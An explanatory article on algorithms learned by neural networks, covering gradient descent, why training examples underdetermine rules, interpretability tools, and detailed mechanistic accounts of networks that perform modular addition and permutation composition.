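# Algorithms that neural networks learn from data, and how well their behaviour in new settings can be predicted

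## How training produces an algorithm that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Together, the weights determine which output each input produces. Engineers start with random weights and, rather than working out better ones by hand, run a training program that changes them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Sometimes the trained network follows a definite procedure for the task, called a learned algorithm, whose steps nobody wrote but a person can write down after training.

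### Gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is half the squared error, which is 8 here. The gradient is the slope of the loss as *w* increases. Here it is −8, so a small increase in *w* would lower the loss.

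Each step of gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes *w* from 1 to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 2.88. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. The steps shrink as *w* approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

Real training does the same to millions or billions of weights at once, usually using a small random batch of examples at each step. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball ends in a hollow, which may not be the deepest one. The updates depend only on the size of the error, not on any prescribed method for getting the answers.

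A few hand-set weights are enough to show how a network can encode an algorithm. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, and 0 otherwise. As Hanada shows, weights of 1 and 1 with *b* = −1.5 make it an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Changing *b* to −0.5 makes it an OR gate. Flipping all three signs in the AND gate makes it a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. No single unit can compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, because a unit can only split the possible inputs with a straight line. A two-layer network can compute XOR by taking the NAND and OR of the inputs, then the AND of the two results. Its nine weights and biases encode a program with three gates. Any logic circuit can be built from such units, so a large enough network can in principle carry out any program made of logic gates, but this doesn't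 tell us which program gradient descent will find.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and stores its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, it combines the old state with the new item to produce the next state. It uses the same weights every time, so it can process inputs of any length. In simple recurrent networks, however, the trace of an early item fades, typically within about ten steps by Hanada's estimate.

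The transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions of a text in parallel. It first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through two alternating kinds of layer.

An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at each position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In effect, the head copies information from the positions that match best. The other kind of layer, a multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Every layer adds its result to its input, so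 later layers still have access to the original input. At the end, the network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Engineers choose this architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent), but, as Hanada writes, "We do not specify which head learns which kind of relation." *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares training to industrial chemistry. AI engineers, like chemists, control the ingredients and conditions, and they can forecast the loss that a training run will reach. But chemists also know in advance what properties their product will have, and AI engineers do not.

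### Algorithm, lookup table, heuristic

Suppose a network is trained on 3,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It could fit those examples in very different ways.

The network could store the 3,000 answers in a lookup table, which has no rule for the other 7,000 sums. It could use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs. For example, adding digit by digit and ignoring carries gives the right answer for the 55% of sums whose units digits add up to 9 or less. Or it could add the columns and carry, which works for every pair and would work for longer numbers too. Heuristics are easy to pick up from real data. In Hanada's example, several huskies in a set of dog pictures stand in snow, so the rule "snow means dog" lowers the error.

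*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. This is its reply to the objection that any network is already an algorithm, since its weights specify exactly which multiplications to do. By this standard, an arbitrary setting of the weights need not have an algorithm, so saying that a network has one is a substantial claim. The column method easily meets the standard, but a list of 3,000 answers does not, because it grows with every example stored.

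Trained networks seldom fit neatly into one class. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks may memorise answers or use faulty heuristics, but maintain that researchers have found genuine algorithms in at least some cases. The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. A network can also change class during training. This seems to happen in grokking, where accuracy on examples kept out of training rises late.

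The neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels of describing an information-processing system helps clarify what kind of claim this is. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the first level as the goal of the computation, stated as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The second is the representations and algorithm that carry out the mapping, and the third is the physical or software medium in which they run. For the adding network, the first level is the mapping from numbers to their sum. The second could be column addition, counting up by ones, or something stranger. The third is many matrix multiplications on a chip.

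A claim about a learned algorithm belongs to the middle level. Correct outputs cannot establish such a claim, since different algorithms, such as column addition and counting up, give the same sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation's intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, to match the network's own, layer by layer. They also point out that researchers know essentially everything about the lowest level of a network, down to the exact value of every weight, yet the middle level does not follow from it in any obvious way.

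Gradient descent is itself an algorithm, and people did write it. Davies and Khakzar note that earlier uses of Marr's levels in machine learning put the training method at the middle level, which leaves out the trained network's own procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the distinction between algorithm and implementation, so the levels are less separate than Marr's scheme suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the dispute over whether different networks share one solution came from comparing them without specifying the level.

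### Why examples do not fix a rule

Imagine a network that receives a short list of numbers and must return one of them. These are its training examples:

| List | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 7 |
| 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9 | 9 |

The rule "return the largest number" fits all three examples. So does "return the last number", because every list happens to be in ascending order. On the list 8, 3, 5, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 5.

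If the source of the training examples produces only ascending lists, then a new list such as 2, 6, 9 is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as those examples. The list 8, 3, 5 is out-of-distribution, meaning that the source never or hardly ever produces lists of that kind. Engineers usually test a network on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. Held-out examples from the same source are also in-distribution, so a network with either rule would score 100% on them.

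A million more ascending lists would not help, but a single list out of order would. A corollary in *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery from data, gives the precise reason. If two mechanisms produce identical observations, a dataset of any size has the same probability under both, so every estimation method gives the same spread of answers whichever mechanism is the true one.

Philosophers knew of this problem long before machine learning. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) describes Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus", which agrees with plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A child who has only added smaller numbers has no evidence against quus. No sensible learner would arrive at quus, so something other than the examples must rule it out.

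He and Wu prove a theorem about this puzzle. If a learner's responses depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as an item's position in a list, then for every training size there is another learner that responds identically throughout training but differently on some longer input. If each response instead depends only on a finite set of possible situations, there is some input size such that every learner of this restricted kind that is right on all inputs up to that size is also right on all longer inputs that fit in its memory. For example, one procedure for reversing a string involves only eight situations, all of which occur by length 2. The guarantee depends on this restriction on the learner and on training that covers every input up to the given size, which the ascending lists do not.

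Training data can fail to show which of two rules is true even when the rules differ slightly on that data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compared the sine function with a polynomial that stays within about 1.1% of it between −π and π but diverges sharply outside that range. They show that with *n* noisy examples, noise of size σ and a typical gap ε between the two rules, no test can guarantee a probability above Φ(√*n*·ε/2σ) of picking the true rule, whichever of the two it is. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and 100 examples, that ceiling is about 69%. With 10,000 examples it is practically 100%, so enough data can distinguish rules that nearly agree on it, though not rules that agree exactly.

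Yet a network may not follow a rule even when the data single it out. Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network on noiseless values of the sine, which in principle identify the function. Its error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network given sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x* had an error of 0.3% in both regions. Its success is not very surprising, because sin *x* was one of its inputs. The first network's failure is more informative, because nothing in its performance inside the window indicated that it would fail outside.

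Networks can also go wrong in different directions. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) reports an experiment with ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of three sizes of training region, the networks fitted noiseless data equally well inside the region but tended to diverge from one another outside it.

### Tools for reading a network

If examples and test scores don't show whether a network has learned to pick the largest item or the last one, one can test it on a list whose largest item isn't last. That works when somebody has thought of both rules. The alternative is to reverse engineer the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They add that researchers have too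 often treated the hypotheses as conclusions.

The most direct method is to inspect the weights. Anyone can work out what the XOR network does from its nine numbers. Unlike any other tool, this gives a conclusion that holds for every input, because the weights don't change with the input. The method is hard to use on large networks, partly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

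A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity off a network's activations, the numbers that its parts produce while it processes an input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Davies and Khakzar warn that a sufficiently flexible probe may learn the task by itself. The choice of inputs can also make a probe's result ambiguous. In an ascending list the largest number is also the last, so probes for the two would train on the same labels and could not show which one the network represents.

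Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. Researchers remove the part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, then check whether the output gets worse. Worse output indicates that the network relied on the part for those inputs, but doesn't show what information the part carried. The result can also be misleading, because activations that the network never produces on its own may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the task.

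Activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, shows more directly what information a part of the network carries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound-classifying transformer on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of its first multilayer perceptron with that perceptron's output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed to match. Swaps in the second or third perceptron also changed the answer, so the information that decides it is located early in the network.

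Swapping activations between two inputs reveals only what differs between them. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, swapping activations between a prompt about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy can locate what makes the network answer Paris rather than Rome, but not what makes it answer with a city in both cases.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these tests into a standard: a pattern of activity represents a property only if a probe can recover the property from it, removing the pattern harms performance, and adding the pattern when the input lacks the property makes the network treat that input as having it. The standard is demanding and sensible, but researchers can check it only on the inputs they try, so a part of the network that passes on ascending lists may do something else on an unsorted list such as 8, 3, 5.

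Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that when networks perform equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, the cause lies in their internal algorithms and representations. Sharkey and colleagues go further and call accurate prediction in new settings "arguably impossible" without understanding the internals, though they list such prediction among the field's open problems. It remains to be established when knowing the training data, or the internals, is enough to predict what a network will do elsewhere. For the list 8, 3, 5, two answers are consistent with the training data, but anyone able to read the weights could tell which one the network will give.

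## Reading the algorithm of one small network from its weights

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 and 71 add up to 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this and worked out from its weights how it computes the answers. The network uses trigonometry, which a programmer would be unlikely to choose for this task.

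The network reads three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one attention layer with four heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron with 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, or about 3,830, and accuracy on the rest ended up close to 100%. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 55 comes after 54, and the network could only learn the order of the numbers from the sums.

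### Adding numbers by adding angles

A dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 112, can represent a number *n* by the position of its hand. The hand starts at mark 0 and moves forward *k* marks *n* times, where *k* is a fixed whole number called the frequency. It ends at an angle of 2π*kn*/113, where 2π is a full turn. Full turns don't change where the hand points, just as multiples of 113 don't change a sum modulo 113, so two numbers can be added modulo 113 by adding their angles.

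At frequency 14, the number 55 is at mark 92, because 14 × 55 = 770, which is six full turns of 113 marks plus 92 marks. Likewise, 71 is at mark 90. For the sum 55 + 71, the two positions add up to 182 marks, or one full turn plus 69 marks. The number 13 is also at mark 69, and because 113 is prime, it is the only number from 0 to 112 at that mark.

The network doesn't hold the angles themselves, but the two coordinates of the hand, its cosine and sine. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. That takes multiplication, according to two identities from school trigonometry. With *w* standing for 2π*k*/113, they are:

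cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

At frequency 14, 55 has cosine 0.39 and sine −0.92, and 71 has cosine 0.29 and sine −0.96. The angle-addition identities give their sum a cosine of −0.77 and a sine of −0.64, which are the coordinates of mark 69.

Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves. It has four steps:

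1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the cosines and sines of *a* and *b* at a few "key" frequencies. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, these are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the perceptron combine them into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) at each key frequency.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). For a given candidate, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so fixed weights can do this step.
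4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

The score of a candidate is thus the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the five values of *k*. Each cosine equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other. In principle one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 against 1 for 13, because eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. These are the scores of four candidates for 55 + 71 if all five frequencies count equally:

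| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The next-highest score is 2.59, shared by 29 and 110. The number 14 is next to the correct answer but scores far lower, so being close to the correct answer doesn't raise a candidate's score. The trained network doesn't weight its frequencies exactly equally, but the principle is the same.

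### The evidence

Correct answers alone don't show which algorithm a network uses, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm's intermediate steps inside the network. They offer four kinds of evidence.

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 distinct frequencies, and a random list would contain all of them to some degree. The network's embedding contained only six with any appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The attention heads, neurons and logits all rose and fell periodically with *a* and *b*. This suggests that the network uses waves in its computation, but it doesn't show what the network does with them.

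The weights from the neurons to the logits provide more specific evidence. The algorithm requires them to extract ten quantities from the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from ten such directions differed from the actual weight matrix by less than 0.55% of that matrix's norm. Along each direction, a multiple of a single function, either cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity as *a* and *b* changed. A sum of five cosines with only five adjustable coefficients accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits across all pairs and candidates.

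At the equals sign, each attention head divides its attention almost entirely between *a* and *b*. The share that goes to *a* is close to one half plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in *a* and the same wave in *b*. In two of the heads, the copied information is made mostly of cosines and sines at the frequency of that wave. Because a head multiplies what it copies by its attention, these two heads produce products like those in the identities. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns and copy nearly the same information, so together they only strengthen the original waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with cosines and sines of one frequency and products of pairs of them explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation. The output weights of these neurons also contain only that frequency.

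Finally, the researchers tested the account with ablations. If it is right, the network should work nearly as well with only the parts the account describes, and fail when those parts are removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
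|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine terms of *w*(*a* + *b*) in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss a lot, while removing any other frequency did no harm. In three of the rows the simplified network did better than the original, which suggests that the parts the account leaves out are mostly noise. But all the losses except the last are tiny, so these improvements matter less than the contrast between the small losses and the last one, 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

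The account is still a simplification. For instance, it ignores a path that carries information around the perceptron. Cutting that path left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss to between three and four times its original value, so the path contributes a little. The researchers also found the same algorithm in four more training runs of the same design, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the algorithm in a recurrent network too, where interventions on the weights showed that accuracy depended on the frequencies.

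### How unreliable neurons combine into a reliable answer

The 2023 analysis did not explain how the perceptron computes the products that the identities require. A ReLU does not multiply, and the two attention heads that produce products do so mainly at frequencies 35 and 52, which leaves three frequencies to the perceptron. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the analysis described only the perceptron's inputs and outputs. Nanda likewise later conceded about *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the first write-up of the work, that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

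Yip and colleagues studied transformers that add modulo 59, with attention fixed at one half so that the perceptron receives the average of the two numbers' vectors. Such networks learn the "pizza" variant of the algorithm rather than the original transformer's "clock". Each neuron handled mainly one frequency. Its input weights and its output weights each traced a wave, and the output wave's phase, or sideways shift, was almost exactly twice the input wave's. They showed that summing over neurons with many phases approximates the area under a curve, and that the exact area is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This let them put a limit on the perceptron's error for all inputs without running it on every pair.

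In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) completed the account for a simpler network, which has no attention and adds modulo 23 using 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has one input weight for every number, which it applies to both *x* and *y*, and one output weight for every candidate answer *j*. After training on all 529 pairs, a neuron's input weight for the number *n* was close to a multiple of cos(ω*n* + φ), and its output weight for *j* was close to a multiple of cos(ω*j* + 2φ), where ω is 2π*k*/23 and φ is the neuron's input phase. The output phase was again twice the input phase. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies that exist for this modulus. Within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all neurons had weights of similar size.

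The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The neuron receives cos(ω*x* + φ) + cos(ω*y* + φ), which equals 2 cos(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(ω(*x* + *y*)/2 + φ). Squaring a cosine produces a cosine of twice the angle, so the result contains cos(ω(*x* + *y*) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight cos(ω*j* + 2φ) yields a term in which 2φ cancels. In full, the neuron's contribution to candidate *j* is proportional to

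cos²(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) × [cos(ω(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + 2 cos(ω*j* + 2φ) + cos(ω(*x* + *y* + *j*) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the signal, which is largest at the right answer and doesn't depend on the phase. The other two terms are noise that varies with the phase, and they add up to zero across neurons if the phases are spread evenly.

Three neurons are enough to show this. Let the sum be 5 + 9 = 14, let all three neurons have frequency 1, and let their phases be 0°, 60° and 120°. The brackets then have these values for the right answer and for the wrong answer 0:

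| Phase of neuron | Candidate 14 (right) | Candidate 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| 60° | 3.62 | −1.93 |
| 120° | −0.27 | −0.84 |
| Sum | 3.00 | −2.33 |

The first neuron favours the wrong answer, but the other two outweigh it. The noise cancels in the sum, leaving three times the signal. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

They also had good reason to replace the ReLU with a square. When they swapped the ReLU in the trained network for the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential function, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100%. With *x* or *x*³, it fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. A ReLU is half of *x* plus half of the absolute value of *x*. When the phases are evenly spread, the *x* half cancels out, leaving the absolute value, which, like the square, is the same for *x* and −*x*. The functions *x* and *x*³ have no such symmetric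 part. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for the ReLU itself. If each neuron has a separate random phase for each of the two numbers and its output phase is the sum of those phases, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Even with perfect cancellation, the combined output has two false peaks, at 2*x* and 2*y*, which He and colleagues found by adding up all the frequencies. The peaks arise because the factor cos²(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) is the same for all neurons of one frequency but differs between frequencies. For 5 + 9, the right answer 14 scores 10.5 in suitable units, 10 and 18 score 4.75 each, and every other candidate scores −1. The network still gets the sum right, because converting logits to probabilities exaggerates differences, and training can make the weights large enough to make the false peaks negligible.

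To test how much the even spread matters, the researchers built networks of 128 neurons directly from the formulas. The loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11 frequencies and phases spread around the whole circle, and 1.64 with a single frequency. With all the frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, it was 4.82, worse than guessing.

This explanation is about as complete as any for a trained network, but it applies most exactly to a network that differs from the original transformer. The transformer's attention heads do some of the multiplying, and it uses only 5 of its 56 frequencies, so the arithmetic of the false peaks doesn't apply to it unchanged. Its neurons are still divided by frequency, at least for 433 of the 512. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same combination of single frequencies, aligned phases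 and even spread in networks trained on a generalised task, in which each input is a pair of numbers that wrap around separately.

### What the held-out pairs can show

The transformer must have some rule that works for new combinations, because a lookup table could not explain its accuracy on pairs left out of training. Even a table that used the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* would cover only about 30% of those pairs.

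The test pairs are new combinations of numbers the network saw in training. Each of the 113 numbers occurs in 225 of the possible pairs, so on average it appeared in about 67 training examples. The test pairs come from the same finite set as the training pairs, so the network's success on them is in-distribution. For most of their analysis, He and colleagues trained the 23-number network on every pair, which left no test set. Their account of the final weights explains how the network computes sums, and would be just as valid if no pair had been held out.

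The transformer also can't be tested on larger numbers, because it has no input for 113 or above. Fourier multiplication works for any whole number, but the network never calculates a cosine from a number. Its embedding is a table with one learned vector for each number from 0 to 112, and if an engineer added a symbol for 113, nothing in the existing weights would give it the right vector. The learned algorithm therefore starts from a lookup table, but one with an entry for each of the 113 numbers rather than for each of the 12,769 pairs.

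Anyone can run the network on all 12,769 input pairs, so nobody needs the algorithm to find out what it will answer. This limits what the case can show about predicting behaviour in new settings. Tests on altered networks are more demanding. The account correctly implies that removing the key frequencies will destroy performance, and that *x*⁴ can replace the ReLU but *x*³ cannot. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a great deal of manual work on a task that a single circuit solves, while larger models use many circuits.

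An experiment with faulty training data shows how reading a network's weights could mislead. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97. Their input weights were closer to square waves than to cosines, but in the neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase again equalled the sum of the two input phases. Swaroop then trained further networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. These networks got only 0.40% of held-out sums right, less than the 1% expected from guessing, yet many of their neurons still had recognisable frequencies and phases. When Swaroop replaced the weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The algorithm was largely present in the original weights, but other structure in them overrode it. Someone who read only the frequencies and phases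 would have wrongly predicted nearly perfect addition.

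## Comparing networks that solve the same task

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internal mechanisms. If it is true, researchers who work out how one network operates also learn about others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all networks trained in similar ways contain the same circuits, from a weak form, in which they share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Modular addition is a good test case because researchers can check whether other networks also use the Fourier algorithm.

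### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed so that every head weighted both numbers equally. The researchers closely compared one network of each kind. Both placed the numbers around circles and got every held-out pair right. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Fourier algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock because it adds two angles. The other used a different method, which they call the pizza.

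The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9. Each of the other sums has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on.

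With *w* standing for 2π*k*/59, the midpoint of *a* and *b* has the coordinates

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The direction of the midpoint is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. These are the resulting scores for a candidate answer *c*:

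Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. A single pizza therefore gives the same output for both pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

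This weakness helps distinguish the two algorithms. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues measure this with "distance irrelevance", the average spread of those scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. A low value indicates a pizza network. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether a small change to the vector for *a* affects the logits in the same way as the same change to the vector for *b*. The two effects should match in a pizza network, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but generally not in a clock network, which multiplies them. The researchers also reduced each network's embedding to its main circles, one for each frequency.

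| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. In this case, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

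To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks of different widths and varied the proportion of attention that was learned rather than fixed, from 0 to 1. Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low proportions and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a clear boundary between them. The switch came at a higher proportion in wider networks. The researchers attribute this to the linear layers, which become more capable with width, while attention still contributes only a single number for each pair of positions. At a width of 1,024, they obtained the pizza algorithm after several tries even with fully learned attention. Widening a network could therefore change the algorithm it learns, even if the data and test accuracy stay the same.

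Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. The comparison also covers only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect held-out accuracy and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

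### Networks that multiply permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group can be thought of as a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the set. One operation changes nothing, and each can be undone by an operation in the set. Turning a dial by whole numbers of marks gives the group of modular addition. Rearrangements of a list, called permutations, form another group, in which order matters. Swapping the first two items of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. A list of five items has 120 permutations. In the task that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the network receives two of these and must name the permutation that has the same effect as doing both in a row.

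Their proposed algorithm turns permutations into matrices using a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to performing the operations in sequence. For five items, the simplest kind uses 5 × 5 matrices with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, showing which item goes where. The sum of a matrix's diagonal, called the trace, counts the items that stay in place. To check whether *a* and *b* together equal a candidate *c*, the algorithm multiplies the matrices for *a*, *b* and the inverse of *c*. If the candidate is right, every item returns to its place and the trace is 5; otherwise the trace is lower.

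Chughtai and colleagues argue that networks do this with irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. The "standard" representation is what remains of the 5 × 5 matrices after removing the one direction that no permutation changes, so its matrices are 4 × 4. The "sign" representation is a single number, 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. For modular addition, the relevant irreducible representations are rotations at single frequencies, so the clock is a special case of this method.

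In the network the researchers examined most closely, traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matches the standard product matrix raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. But which representations the networks learned, and how many, varied across 50 random seeds, so the researchers concluded that only weak universality holds. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* later gave this conclusion some theoretical support by proving, for an idealised form of training and any finite group, that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. In groups where the order of composition doesn't matter, the random starting weights make all the non-trivial representations equally likely.

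Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave the fifth item in place. It divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. In this example, the permutations in one coset send the fifth item to first place, those in another send it to second place, and so on.

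In their account, a neuron might test whether the item that starts in fifth place ends in first place. It adds one number for each permutation:

| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves the fifth item here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation moves this item to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the two places match, so if the neuron is active, the item cannot end in first place. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so this neuron misses some mismatches, but another neuron with the signs reversed detects them. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and final place identifies the permutation.

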